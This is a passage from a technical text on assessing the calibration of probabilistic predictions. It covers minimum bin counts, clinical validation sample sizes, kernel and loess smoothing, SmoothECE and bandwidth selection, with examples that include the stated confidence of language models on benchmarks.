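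When a model is nearly always confident, its low-confidence bins are sparse. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini*, plotted the stated confidence of OpenAI's language models against their accuracy on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems. For clarity, they omitted bins with fewer than 30 responses. They also left out two models, o1 and o3-mini, because these tended to state 100% confidence on every answer. At an accuracy of about 97%, 30 responses give a precision of about ±0.06, so the minimum was adequate for the remaining points. But o4-mini had an average confidence of 99%, so the omitted bins very likely included most of its low-confidence answers, which would have shown whether it was less accurate when it was less confident.

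### Minimum counts in use

Published minimums rest on quite different grounds, and few of them come from a target precision.

Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, propose test-based calibration error, the percentage of predictions that a binomial test rejects as inconsistent with the outcomes in their bin. They form the bins with a modified version of the standard algorithm for isotonic regression, which can otherwise produce bins with very few or very many cases. Each bin must hold between one-twentieth and one-fifth of all cases, so there are always between 5 and 20 bins. The algorithm goes through the cases in order of prediction and treats each new case as a small bin. It merges neighbouring bins if their combined size doesn't exceed the minimum, or if the observed rate doesn't rise from one to the next and the merged bin would stay within the maximum. Because of the size limits,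 a bin sometimes has a slightly lower observed rate than the one before it, which ordinary isotonic regression never allows.

With 200 cases, the minimum is 10. In the running example, the five cases above 0.8 would have to share a bin with at least the next five. With the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, which Matsubara and colleagues also used, the minimum is 2,500. A minimum that grows with the dataset limits the number of bins but doesn't guarantee a particular precision. At p = 0.5, the margin of error for a bin of the minimum size is ±0.31 in the small dataset and ±0.02 in the large one.

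There is little evidence for these limits. On one dataset, Matsubara and colleagues found an average error within a bin of 0.132 for ordinary isotonic regression, 0.077 for their size-limited bins and 0.047 for ten equal-mass bins. But they define this error as the variance of the outcomes in a bin, ȳ(1 − ȳ). This variance depends only on how close the observed rate ȳ is to 0 or 1, not on the number of cases, so it can't show that larger bins estimate their rates better. Matsubara and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how many cases a bin needs, and suggest that power analysis could help.

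Pathak and colleagues give no figure for the minimum count in their rule for merging bins of thunderstorm forecasts. That minimum can conflict with the rule's maximum bin width of 0.1. If a 0.1-wide stretch of the scale holds too few forecasts, the analyst must break one of the limits or leave a gap in the curve. Under the same maximum width, the last bin of the running example could not extend below 0.7, however few cases it held.

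Any minimum for such data has to allow for correlation between forecasts. The forecasts are for points on a 3-kilometre grid, and each probability averages over a square of 11 by 11 grid cells. Two adjacent points share 110 of their 121 cells, so a thousand forecasts in a bin may all describe one storm. The 929 forecast runs came from roughly 60 days, and a minimum number of distinct days or storms would be a better guide to the noise than a minimum number of grid points.

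A fixed bin size appears in the calibration error of a well-known benchmark for language models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, collected very difficult academic questions and asked each model to state a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. Their measure is the root-mean-square calibration error,

√(Σₖ (nₖ/n)(ȳₖ − f̄ₖ)²),

computed with code by Hendrycks and colleagues. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, the code runs with its default settings. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, an adaptation of a calibration function by Hendrycks, the default target is 100 cases per bin. The benchmark's bins therefore almost certainly hold 100 answers each, which makes 25 bins for its 2,500 questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes the measure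 as using 20 equal-width bins, which does not match that code.

The figure of 100 seems to be a convention, since *AugMix* (2019), a paper on making image classifiers more robust, had already used bins of 100 predictions. Bins of this size work well enough for the benchmark. The expected squared gap of a calibrated bin is p(1 − p)/100, so noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model a score of at most 5%, while leaderboard scores range from 20% to 89%.

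Other benchmarks use smaller bins to fit smaller datasets. *AssertBench* (2025) uses bins of 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which asks models to prove results in theoretical computer science, follows Humanity's Last Exam but uses bins of 40 for its 398 problems. Bins of 100 would have left it with only three or four points. With 40 cases per bin, noise can contribute up to 8% to the calibration error, so a perfectly calibrated model could score 8%. Fixed bin sizes also handle tied confidences poorly. If a model gives 600 answers with a confidence of 95%, they fill about six bins of 100, and which answers share a bin depends on the sorting routine.

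### Rules of thumb for whole samples

Medical researchers usually set a minimum for the whole dataset. When they validate a model on new patients, they commonly require at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without. For a flexible calibration curve, they require 200 of each, the number Van Calster and colleagues suggested for establishing moderate calibration. The rules count both groups because risk is hard to estimate from only ten events, even in a dataset of a thousand patients.

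Snell, Archer and colleagues tested these rules by simulation in *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021). They varied how common the event was (about 5% to 50%), how widely the predictions spread, and the expected number of events (50 to 800). For each combination, they simulated 500 validation studies of a well-calibrated model and recorded the average width of the 95% confidence intervals.

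The calibration slope was the hardest measure to estimate. When the event was rare and the predictions varied widely, 100 events gave an interval about 0.4 wide, for example from 0.8 to 1.2. When the event was common or the predictions varied less, the same precision required more than 300 events. When the predictions varied least, the interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events, which is too wide to distinguish a good slope from a very poor one.

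The theory of logistic regression explains this. If the model is calibrated, the standard error (SE) of the slope satisfies approximately

n = 1 / (SE² × w × V),

where w is the average of f(1 − f), and V is the variance of the predictions on the log-odds scale, with each prediction weighted by f(1 − f). A slope describes how outcomes change as predictions change, so predictions that hardly vary contain little information about it. Halving their spread on the log-odds scale cuts V to about a quarter and roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. The 100- and 200-event rules ignore V altogether.

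Snell and colleagues also examined a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that about 22% of the patients had. With 461 patients and 100 events, the interval for the slope was 0.46 wide on average, and with 200 events it was 0.33. Narrowing it to 0.2 required 2,430 patients and 531 events. An interval 0.1 wide for the AUC required only 385 patients. A validation study can therefore be large enough to measure discrimination well but far too small to assess calibration.

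Snell and colleagues acknowledge that a precise slope does not guarantee a precise curve either. They expected that precision within each tenth of the probability scale would need even larger samples. Under their assumed distribution of predictions, only about nine of 2,430 patients would have a predicted risk above 90%. Getting 35 patients in that range, enough for a precision of roughly ±0.10, would take a sample of nearly 10,000.

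### A tailored calculation

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the sample size for the particular model and population instead of using the rules of thumb. Those rules can give a sample that is too small, or one that is larger than necessary and wastes time and money. The researcher makes assumptions about the new population, chooses an acceptable interval width for each performance measure, calculates the sample size needed for each, and uses the largest.

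Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether an adult admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. It had performed well on 8,239 patients in London, but it needed testing again after vaccines arrived. They assumed that 43% of the new patients would deteriorate, that the model's AUC would still be 0.77, and that it would be well calibrated. They approximated the spread of its predictions with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, matched to a published histogram.

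The target width for the slope was 0.3. A 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide, so the standard error has to be 0.0765. For the assumed distribution, w is about 0.185 and V about 0.97, and their product is 0.180. The formula then gives

n = 1 / (0.0765² × 0.180) ≈ 949 patients,

of whom about 408 would deteriorate. The other measures needed fewer:

| Measure | Target interval width | Patients | Events |
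|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of observed to predicted events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 0.3 | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

Net benefit weighs correctly treated patients against those treated unnecessarily. The study needs 949 patients, about twice as many as the 200-event rule would require.

It is hard to judge whether a slope interval 0.3 wide is good enough, so Riley and colleagues add a check that doesn't depend on the slope. The researcher simulates 100 or 200 datasets of the proposed size from a perfectly calibrated model, draws a calibration curve for each, and plots them all together. The spread shows how far a single study's curve might stray by chance. For the COVID-19 model, they found the following:

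| Patients | Events | Spread of the curves in most regions |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

With 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, the curves at a prediction of 0.9 ranged from about 0.6 to 1. Riley and colleagues judged 949 patients a sensible target, because more than doubling that number narrowed the spread of the curves only a little. The simple formula for bins supports a similar target, since splitting 949 patients into ten equal-mass bins puts about 95 in each, almost exactly the 96 needed for ±0.10 at p = 0.5.

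Assuming a slope of 0.9 or an AUC of 0.72 would have reduced the required sample size below 949 patients, while assuming a narrower spread of predictions would have increased it. If nobody knows the likely spread, Riley and colleagues suggest a pilot study, whose patients can count towards the final sample. At a minimum, they want the curves to be precise around the thresholds at which doctors make decisions.

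### What to fix before seeing the outcomes

In the running example, the treatment of five cases moves the ECE between 0.030 and 0.044 and the largest gap between 0.05 and 0.30. An analyst who chooses the treatment after seeing those figures can pick almost any verdict on the top of the scale. The analyst may safely look at the predictions first, since they show which bins will be sparse. The outcomes should stay hidden until the analyst has written down:

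- the decision thresholds that matter and the margin of error acceptable near each;
- the bin edges, or the rule that sets them, and the minimum count that follows from the margin;
- what happens to a bin below the minimum and, if it is merged, with which neighbour;
- the type of interval, and whether the ECE includes cases from bins that the plot leaves out.

A minimum number of events should be applied to the number the model predicts, which is known in advance. Applying it to observed events biases the curve. For example, a calibrated bin of 50 cases with a predicted probability of 0.10 has five events on average. If the analyst plots the bin only when at least five events occur, it will appear in about 57% of samples. Its average observed rate in those samples will be 0.13, so the model will seem to underestimate the risk.

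For a new study, the analyst should also record the sample size and the assumptions behind it: the event rate, the AUC, the expected calibration and the spread of predictions. Riley and colleagues point out that researchers who follow TRIPOD, the reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, are already expected to explain how they arrived at their sample size. Riley and colleagues also allow for missing data, so if 5% of patients are likely to have incomplete records, the COVID-19 study should recruit 999 patients to end up with 949.

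Often the dataset already exists and its size is fixed. The analyst can then use the same formulas to calculate, before obtaining the data, how precise the estimates will be. If the precision is only ±0.25 at the threshold where doctors start treatment, the analyst can't use the dataset to determine whether the model is calibrated there.

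## Kernel smoothing of calibration curves

A bin gives equal weight to every case between its edges and none to a case just outside them. Kernel smoothing replaces the edges with weights that fall gradually with distance. To estimate the event rate at a probability t, the analyst averages the outcomes of all the cases, giving most weight to those with predictions close to t. The usual formula is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published in 1964:

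μ̂(t) = Σᵢ K(t, fᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(t, fᵢ).

The kernel K sets the weights. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(t, f) = exp(−(t − f)²/(2σ²)),

where σ is the bandwidth. A case exactly at t has a weight of 1, a case one bandwidth away has 0.61, and a case three bandwidths away has 0.01. If K were 1 inside a bin and 0 outside it, the formula would give the bin's observed rate, so binning is a special case.

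Here is the calculation for t = 0.6, with six predictions and a bandwidth of 0.1:

| Prediction | Outcome | Distance from 0.6 | Weight | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.882 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.135 | 0 |

The weights add up to 3.366 and the last column to 2.213, so the estimate is 2.213/3.366, or about 0.66. Repeating this for about a hundred values of t gives the whole curve. If the prediction of 0.70 rose to 0.701, its weight would fall from 0.607 to 0.600 and the estimate would change by less than 0.001. With bins, the same change could move the case into another bin.

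In *Plotting p Against X*, Copas (1983) proposed a smoother of this general kind for plotting the probability of an event against any quantitative variable. When the variable is a model's prediction, the plot is a calibration curve.

### Choosing the bandwidth

Bandwidth has the same effect on a smoothed curve as bin width has on a binned one. If it is too small, each point depends on only a few outcomes and the curve follows the noise, while too large a bandwidth smooths out real miscalibration. The next table assumes that every prediction in the running example equals the mean prediction of its bin. It gives the height of the smoothed curve at 0.90, where the original bin had three events in five cases, and the average height the curve would have there if the model were calibrated.

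| Bandwidth | Curve at 0.90 | Curve at 0.90 if calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.04 |

The narrowest kernel gives the same result as the bin. The widest kernel gives the fifteen cases at 0.71 a total weight of 9.6, almost twice that of the five cases at 0.90. The apparent miscalibration then nearly disappears, much as it did when the analyst merged the top two bins.

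A wide kernel also flattens real bends in the calibration curve. Suppose the true error r(f) = μ(f) − f is a sine wave with period 0.5. If the predictions are evenly spread, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ multiplies the wave's amplitude by exp(−2π²σ²/0.5²), except near the ends of the probability scale. A bandwidth of 0.05 preserves 82% of the amplitude, 0.10 preserves 45%, and 0.20 preserves 4%.

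The bandwidth is hard to judge from the curve alone. A kernel curve is smooth even where there are almost no data, whereas a binned curve with few cases looks jagged, so readers can tell that it is noisy.

### The effective count

The analyst can calculate how much data lies behind each point. If the cases near t all have the event with probability p, independently, and case i has the weight Kᵢ, then the variance of the weighted average is

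p(1 − p) × ΣKᵢ² / (ΣKᵢ)².

For n equally weighted cases the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The two are equal when n is

effective count = (ΣKᵢ)² / ΣKᵢ².

In the six-case example, the squared weights add up to 2.551, so the effective count is 3.366²/2.551, or 4.4. The estimate of 0.66 is as noisy as a rate from four or five cases.

For 1,000 predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a Gaussian bandwidth of 0.05, the sums are close to integrals. Away from the ends of the scale,

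ΣK ≈ 1,000 × 0.05 × √(2π) ≈ 125.3,

ΣK² ≈ 1,000 × 0.05 × √π ≈ 88.6,

and the effective count is 125.3²/88.6, or about 177. That is as many cases as an equal-width bin 0.177 wide would hold. More generally, a Gaussian kernel has the noise of a bin about 3.5 bandwidths wide, which is useful for comparing a smoothed curve with a binned one.

For a smoothed curve, a minimum effective count can replace the minimum bin count. The analyst chooses a margin of error and draws a solid line only where the effective count reaches the number of cases a bin would need for that margin. The 177 cases in the example exceed the 96 needed for ±0.10 at p = 0.5. In the running example, the effective counts at 0.90 are 5, 10 and 29 for the three bandwidths in the table, so even the widest kernel gives fewer than the 35 needed there for the same margin. Where the effective count is below the minimum, the analyst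 can dash the line or stop it and print the count.

The effective count measures only noise, so an estimate with a large effective count can still be wrong. Widening the kernel eventually brings in more cases, but their predictions are farther from t, which makes them less relevant to the estimate there. A report should therefore give the bandwidth along with the effective count. As with bins, correlated cases carry less information than the same number of independent cases.

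### Bias near 0 and 1

At t = 0 there are no predictions to the left, so the weighted average draws only on cases with higher predictions and the curve comes out too high. At t = 1 it comes out too low for the same reason. With evenly spread predictions and a perfectly calibrated model, the error at each edge is about 0.8 bandwidths. A bandwidth of 0.05 therefore makes the curve start near 0.04 and end near 0.96, and a reader could easily conclude that the model's predictions are too extreme. The same bias occurs away from the edges wherever many more cases lie on one side of t than on the other. This is why a calibrated model's curve would pass through 0.71 at a prediction of 0.90 in the table above.

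One remedy is to reflect the kernel at the boundary, which folds weight that would fall below 0 back onto the scale. Błasiok and Nakkiran use a Gaussian kernel reflected at both ends. Reflection reduces the error near the boundary but not at the boundary itself. At t = 0.05, with a bandwidth of 0.05, a calibrated model's curve should be at 0.05, but it would be at 0.064 with an ordinary kernel and 0.058 with a reflected one. At t = 0, reflection doubles every weight, so the weighted average does not change.

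Local linear fitting works better than taking a weighted average of the outcomes near t. The analyst fits a straight line to those outcomes by weighted least squares and uses its height at t as the estimate. If the calibration function is straight in that neighbourhood, the estimate has no bias, even at the edge. But it is noisier. For the 1,000 evenly spread predictions, the effective count at the edge is about 28, compared with about 89 for the weighted average. A local line can also give estimates below 0 or above 1, which a weighted average never does.

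The analyst can instead keep the simple smoother and compare its curve with a band rather than with the diagonal. The band comes from running the same smoother on outcomes simulated from the predictions, as in Bröcker and Smith's method, so it bends away from the diagonal as a calibrated model's curve would.

### Smoothing on the log-odds scale

A kernel smoother with a bandwidth of 0.05 on the probability scale groups predictions of 0.01 and 0.05 closely, although one risk is five times the other. On the log-odds scale, log(f/(1 − f)), these two predictions are 1.65 apart, while 0.50 and 0.54 are only 0.16 apart. A fixed bandwidth in log-odds therefore covers a narrower range of probabilities near 0 and 1 than in the middle. A bandwidth of 0.2 in log-odds corresponds to a probability bandwidth of about 0.05 at a prediction of 0.5, 0.01 at a prediction of 0.05, and 0.002 at a prediction of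 0.01.

Smoothing on the log-odds scale suits models whose predictions crowd together near zero. *Package 'pmcalibration'*, Rhodes's documentation of an R package for clinical prediction models, lists the log-odds transformation as the default for yes-or-no outcomes. The log-odds scale has no ends, but a model's most extreme predictions still have neighbours on only one side, so some edge bias remains. Predictions of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log-odds, so the analyst must move them slightly inward or handle them separately. This is awkward when a language model reports 100% confidence in most of its answers.

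### Loess and its span

The usual smoother in medical research is loess, short for locally estimated scatterplot smoothing. Loess fits a line or a gentle curve around each point by weighted least squares, so it shares the advantage that local fitting has at the edges. Its neighbourhood contains a fixed share of the cases, called the span, so its width varies, as it does with equal-mass bins. Smoothing with a fixed bandwidth is closer to using equal-width bins.

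The default span in R, 0.75, is very wide. Around a prediction of 0.90 in the running example, the nearest 150 of the 200 cases include every case above 0.2 and half of the lowest bin. Distant cases count for less, but if the neighbourhood reaches down to 0.08, a case at 0.48 still has about 65% of the weight of a case at 0.90. A curve fitted with this span can show a broad tendency to overestimate risk, but not a sudden drop among the top five cases.

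van Klaveren, Austin and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data*, compare the default with a span of 0.25. The narrower span followed local trends more closely, at the risk of fitting noise. Their main subject is patients who leave a study before its end, so that nobody knows whether they later had the event. They count each observed event more heavily according to how likely it was to be missed. If a death at eight years had only a 50% chance of being observed, for instance, it counts as two. They then run ordinary loess on the weighted outcomes.

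They tested this on 2,000 simulated samples of 1,800 patients with coronary artery disease, half of whom, on average, were lost to follow-up within ten years. Across the range of risk, the average absolute bias was between 0.002 and 0.004 in all four scenarios, and the 95% bands contained the true value about 95% of the time. These averages mostly reflect the range of risk where most patients fall. Where the true curve was bent, loess did not fully follow it at the highest predictions, and the bias there reached 0.05.

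Loess was developed for continuous measurements, and its optional protection against outliers is harmful when outcomes are yes or no. The algorithm can refit the curve several times, each time giving less weight to cases far from the previous fit and none to cases more than six times the median distance away. If every patient has a 5% risk and the first fit is correct, patients without the event lie 0.05 from the curve, which is also the median distance, and patients with the event lie 0.95 from it. The cut-off is 6 × 0.05 = 0.30, so the next fit discards every event and the curve drops to zero. The same happens whenever all patients share a risk below one in seven. At a shared risk of 30%, no case is discarded, but a single refit lowers the curve to about 25%.

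R's older *lowess* function makes three of these robustness iterations by default, so the analyst has to switch them off. Rhodes's package calls it with iterations set to 0. Austin and Steyerberg (2013) stress that this setting is important in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*. The newer *loess* function omits the iterations by default.

### What loess curves can detect

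Austin and Steyerberg tested loess curves with a span of 0.75 on simulated datasets of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 cases. In most of the experiments they built a known fault into the model, simulated 500 datasets, and averaged the resulting curves.

| Fault | Average loess curve |
|---|---|
| Omitted curved term, very slight | no sign of the fault |
| Omitted curved term, moderate or strong | clear at all three sample sizes |
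| Omitted yes-or-no predictor and its interaction with another | no sign at any sample size |
| Omitted interaction only | modest sign, if the interaction is strong |
| Calibration slope of 0.6 or 0.7 in new patients | clear |
| Calibration slope of 0.9 in new patients | very hard to see |

In one of the cases with an omitted curved term, the AUC was 0.881 with or without the term, so the calibration curve showed a fault that the AUC, the usual measure of ranking, did not. Omitting a predictor lowered the AUC from 0.802 to 0.691 in the most extreme case, but the curve stayed on the diagonal. A model that lacks a useful predictor can still be moderately calibrated, so this is not a failure of loess. The slope of 0.9 is hard to see because its effect is small. With that slope, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 88%.

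The finding that moderate faults show "at all three sample sizes" applies to the average of 500 curves. Averaging removes most of the noise, but an analyst with one dataset of 500 cases has only a single, noisier curve. Austin and Steyerberg show how much single curves vary in another experiment, in which the model was correct. With events in 10% or 50% of cases, 50 separate curves agreed closely over the range that held most of the predictions and spread apart at the top of the scale. With events in 1% of cases, calibration was difficult to assess in samples of 500 or 1,000 cases, which contain only about five or ten events.

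The curves were also steadier when the model discriminated better. A model with a higher AUC spreads its predictions out more, so more cases fall in the upper part of the scale. The calibration slope estimate becomes more precise for a similar reason.

Austin and Steyerberg also compared loess with ten equal-mass bins. The two methods agreed on average, but the binned points varied more from sample to sample. Part of loess's advantage comes from heavier smoothing, since a span of 0.75 uses three-quarters of the cases for each point and a bin uses a tenth. Fewer bins would also have varied less. The grouped points are still worth plotting because they show whether the smoother has flattened part of the curve. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new patients, plots ten groups alongside a smoothed curve fitted to all the individual outcomes.

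### Reading summary measures off the curve

Once the analyst has a curve μ̂, each case has a distance |μ̂(fᵢ) − fᵢ| between the curve and the diagonal. Rhodes lists the usual summaries of these distances:

- the integrated calibration index (ICI), also written Eavg, is their average;
- E50 is their median;
- E90 is their 90th percentile;
- Emax is their maximum.

The ICI is the smoothed counterpart of binned ECE. E90 is less sensitive to a few cases than Emax is. In the running example, the five cases above 0.8 could determine Emax on their own.

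These measures need no bins, but they still depend on how the curve is smoothed. A wider span usually lowers the ICI, and Rhodes's package offers several other smoothers, including regression splines, that can each give a different value. Like the binned ECE, the ICI is biased upward for a calibrated model, so it needs a simulated baseline.

### SmoothECE

In SmoothECE, Błasiok and Nakkiran offer a measure whose bandwidth the analyst does not have to choose. It smooths the residuals yᵢ − fᵢ instead of the outcomes. At bandwidth σ the measure is

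smECE(σ) = ∫₀¹ |(1/n) Σᵢ K(t, fᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)| dt,

where K is the reflected Gaussian kernel, scaled so that each case's weight integrates to 1. At every t, nearby residuals of opposite sign cancel. The integral adds up what remains.

An advantage of smoothing residuals is that if the model is calibrated, they average zero at every prediction, so their smoothed value is also zero on average, even at the edges. Smoothed outcomes can depart from the diagonal even when the model is calibrated. For example, if a model correctly predicts 0.5 for every case, the smoothed outcome is flat at 0.5, but the smoothed density of its predictions spreads to either side of 0.5, where the diagonal is lower or higher. This creates an apparent error of about 0.8σ.

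The other advantage is that smECE(σ) can never increase as σ grows, because a wider kernel only allows more cancellation. The line from 0 to 1 along which the measure equals the bandwidth does increase, so the two cross exactly once. SmoothECE is the value at the crossing, the σ for which

smECE(σ) = σ.

SmoothECE is the bandwidth that equals the calibration error measured at that bandwidth. A computer finds it by trying a bandwidth, raising it if the measured error is larger than the bandwidth, lowering it if the error is smaller, and repeating until the two match. If every prediction is 0.5 and the event rate is 0.7, the residuals average +0.2, and there are no residuals at other predictions to offset this average. The measured error is 0.2 at every bandwidth, so SmoothECE is 0.2.

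### Distance to calibration

The reason for this choice of bandwidth is that the true ECE can change greatly when the forecasts change only slightly. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says 0.51 before every wet day and 0.49 before every dry one. The event rates at these two forecasts are 1 and 0, so the true ECE is 0.49. If the forecaster had instead said 0.50 every day, a change of only 0.01 in each forecast, the true ECE would have been zero.

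The distance to calibration, written dCE, measures how far the predictions are from a calibrated set. It is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move them, keeping the outcomes fixed, to make them perfectly calibrated. For this forecaster it is at most 0.01. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE is always tied to this distance:

½ dCE ≤ SmoothECE ≤ 2√dCE.

The lower bound holds because adding noise of size σ to the predictions and then correcting them makes them calibrated, and the two steps together move the predictions by at most smECE(σ) + σ, which is 2σ at the crossing. For the forecaster above, SmoothECE is about 0.06, which is larger than the distance of 0.01 but within the upper limit of 0.2 and far below the true ECE of 0.49.

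The bounds are loose, since a SmoothECE of 0.10 is compatible with a distance anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.20. But they mean that a model close to calibration cannot get a large score, and a model far from it cannot get a score near zero. Binned ECE guarantees neither. It would give this forecaster 0.49 with a bin edge at 0.50, and zero with one bin from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Sample size and the published comparison

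SmoothECE also comes with a guarantee for finite samples, which the true ECE cannot have when predictions vary continuously. To estimate smECE(σ) within ε for every bandwidth of at least σ₀, with a probability of at least two-thirds, the analyst needs a number of cases proportional to

1/(σ₀ε²).

The constant is unspecified, so the formula gives the growth rate of the required sample size but not the number of patients to recruit. For detecting an error of size ε, the relevant bandwidth is also about ε, so the required sample size grows like 1/ε³. Halving the detectable error requires eight times as many cases, the same rate as for bins chosen by the cube-root rule.

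Noise also biases SmoothECE upward. For a calibrated model with 1,000 evenly spread predictions, setting the expected noise equal to the bandwidth gives a score of about 0.030, while binned ECE with ten equal-width bins would average 0.031. In the running example, with every case at its bin's mean, SmoothECE is about 0.042 and binned ECE is 0.044. A calibrated model would again score about the same. SmoothECE therefore avoids arbitrary bins but still needs a simulated baseline.

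Błasiok and Nakkiran illustrate the method by plotting the same predictions with binning and with kernel smoothing. The binned ECE is 0.161 with 15 bins, and SmoothECE is 0.138 ± 0.016, with the uncertainty estimated by resampling. Both values indicate substantial miscalibration. The lower value is not necessarily more accurate, because the true error is unknown and SmoothECE is designed never to exceed the true ECE in the whole population.

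Błasiok and Nakkiran's other demonstrations range from 346 daily rain forecasts for the Finnish city of Tampere to 50,000 ImageNet images. In a simulated dataset of 1,000 cases, the true calibration function falls in places as the prediction rises. Kernel smoothing can reproduce such a fall, but isotonic regression cannot, because it assumes the function never decreases. The Finnish forecasts show a limit of kernel smoothing that Błasiok and Nakkiran acknowledge. The forecasters used only multiples of 10%, so using one bin for each value is very reasonable, as it was for the Philadelphia forecasts.

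SmoothECE is also less closely tied to its plotted curve than binned calibration error is to its plot. SmoothECE is computed from smoothed residuals, but the curve shows smoothed outcomes, because adding smoothed residuals to the diagonal could give values outside the range from 0 to 1. The area between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by the density of predictions, can differ from SmoothECE by up to 0.8σ. At the chosen bandwidth, the area can therefore be anywhere from about a fifth of SmoothECE to nearly twice its value.

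### One bandwidth for the curve, another for the error

Suppose a model overestimates every risk, by 0.02 at some predictions and by 0.10 at others. The average residual has the same sign at every prediction, so even a very wide kernel doesn't cancel real errors against each other. With an infinite bandwidth, the estimated ECE is the difference between the average prediction and the base rate. This is the least noisy estimate possible and has almost no bias. But a kernel that wide makes the calibration curve useless, because the curve can't show where the error is 0.02 and where it is 0.10.

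SmoothECE can create the same difficulty. Its bandwidth equals the measured error, so a worse model gets a smoother plot. At 0.138, the value in the published comparison, a Gaussian kernel is as noisy as a bin about half the scale wide, and it preserves only about 22% of the height of the wave described earlier. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend the same bandwidth rule for the diagram, so that it matches the reported error. They acknowledge that this is a compromise, because a bandwidth chosen only to fit the outcomes best would not give SmoothECE its guarantees. An analyst who wants to know where a model fails should draw a second curve with a narrower kernel if the effective count is large enough.

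Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, work out how the bandwidth affects the squared calibration error. If the curve is off by b on average at some prediction and has variance v there, the estimated squared error is too large by

2(μ(f) − f)b + b² + v.

For a calibrated model the first term is zero, so both the bias of the curve and its noise inflate the estimate. The noise can be large when the effective count is small. With an effective count of 10 at p = 0.5, v is 0.025, which adds about as much to the estimate as a real error of 0.16.

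A common rule picks the bandwidth that best describes the density of the predictions, by maximum likelihood. This rule ignores the outcomes altogether. Zhou and colleagues found that it chooses ever narrower kernels as the sample grows, until the estimate at each prediction is little more than the outcome of its nearest neighbour. Their alternative, risk alignment, works as follows:

1. for each candidate bandwidth, estimate the event rate μ̂ᵢ at each prediction from all the other cases;
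2. use it to reconstruct the case's expected Brier score, (μ̂ᵢ − fᵢ)² + μ̂ᵢ(1 − μ̂ᵢ);
3. compare this with the score the case actually received, (yᵢ − fᵢ)²;
4. choose the bandwidth with the smallest sum of squared differences.

For a yes-or-no event the algebra simplifies. The reconstructed score equals fᵢ² + μ̂ᵢ(1 − 2fᵢ) and the actual one equals fᵢ² + yᵢ(1 − 2fᵢ), so the sum in the last step is

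Σᵢ (1 − 2fᵢ)²(μ̂ᵢ − yᵢ)².

This is ordinary cross-validation of the curve, with extra weight for predictions far from 0.5. The analyst predicts each outcome from the other cases, and a case predicted at exactly 0.5 has no influence on the bandwidth. Risk alignment is a rule for fitting the curve well, mainly near 0 and 1, and the analyst then uses the same curve to estimate the error.

### How risk alignment performed

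Zhou and colleagues first used simulated data with 20,000 cases and 4 to 32 classes, for which they knew the true error. They measured calibration one class at a time, treating "this class or not" as the event, and risk alignment estimated the error more accurately than maximum likelihood or bins. When they required the whole vector of class probabilities to be right, kernel estimates got worse as the number of classes grew, because the cases became too sparse. Kernel ridge regression, a slower method, then did better.

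They then tested the class-by-class measure on image and text classifiers, using ten subsets of the data for each. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated squared calibration error, summed over the classes and multiplied by 100, for subsets of 20,000 cases.

| Model and data | 15 equal-width bins | Kernel, maximum likelihood | Kernel, risk alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
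| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 images | 0.36 | 4.76 | 0.82 |
| BERT, Amazon reviews | 2.07 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet images | 9.86 | 28.76 | 4.27 |

Risk alignment had smaller errors than maximum likelihood for every model, by a factor of about 2 to 16. Its advantage over binning was less consistent, and plain binning was better for VGG-16 on both sets of images.

The design of the tests on real data favours risk alignment, though, because the true error was unknown and Zhou and colleagues substituted the estimate that risk alignment gave on the largest available pool of data. A method that gives similar estimates across sample sizes will do well by that standard even if it is wrong in the same way each time. The simulations don't have this problem and are the better evidence. They show that choosing a bandwidth without looking at the outcomes is a mistake, but not whether the extra weight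 on extreme predictions helps, because the only other rule Zhou and colleagues tried for the same kernel was maximum likelihood. An analyst with a yes-or-no event could reasonably use ordinary cross-validation for the curve.

### Kernel measures that draw no curve

Some calibration measures use a kernel without estimating an event rate anywhere. Lane places kernel-based and curve-based measures in a single family, but they work differently. The best-known example is the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) of 2018, whose square is

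(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − fᵢ)(yⱼ − fⱼ) k(fᵢ, fⱼ).

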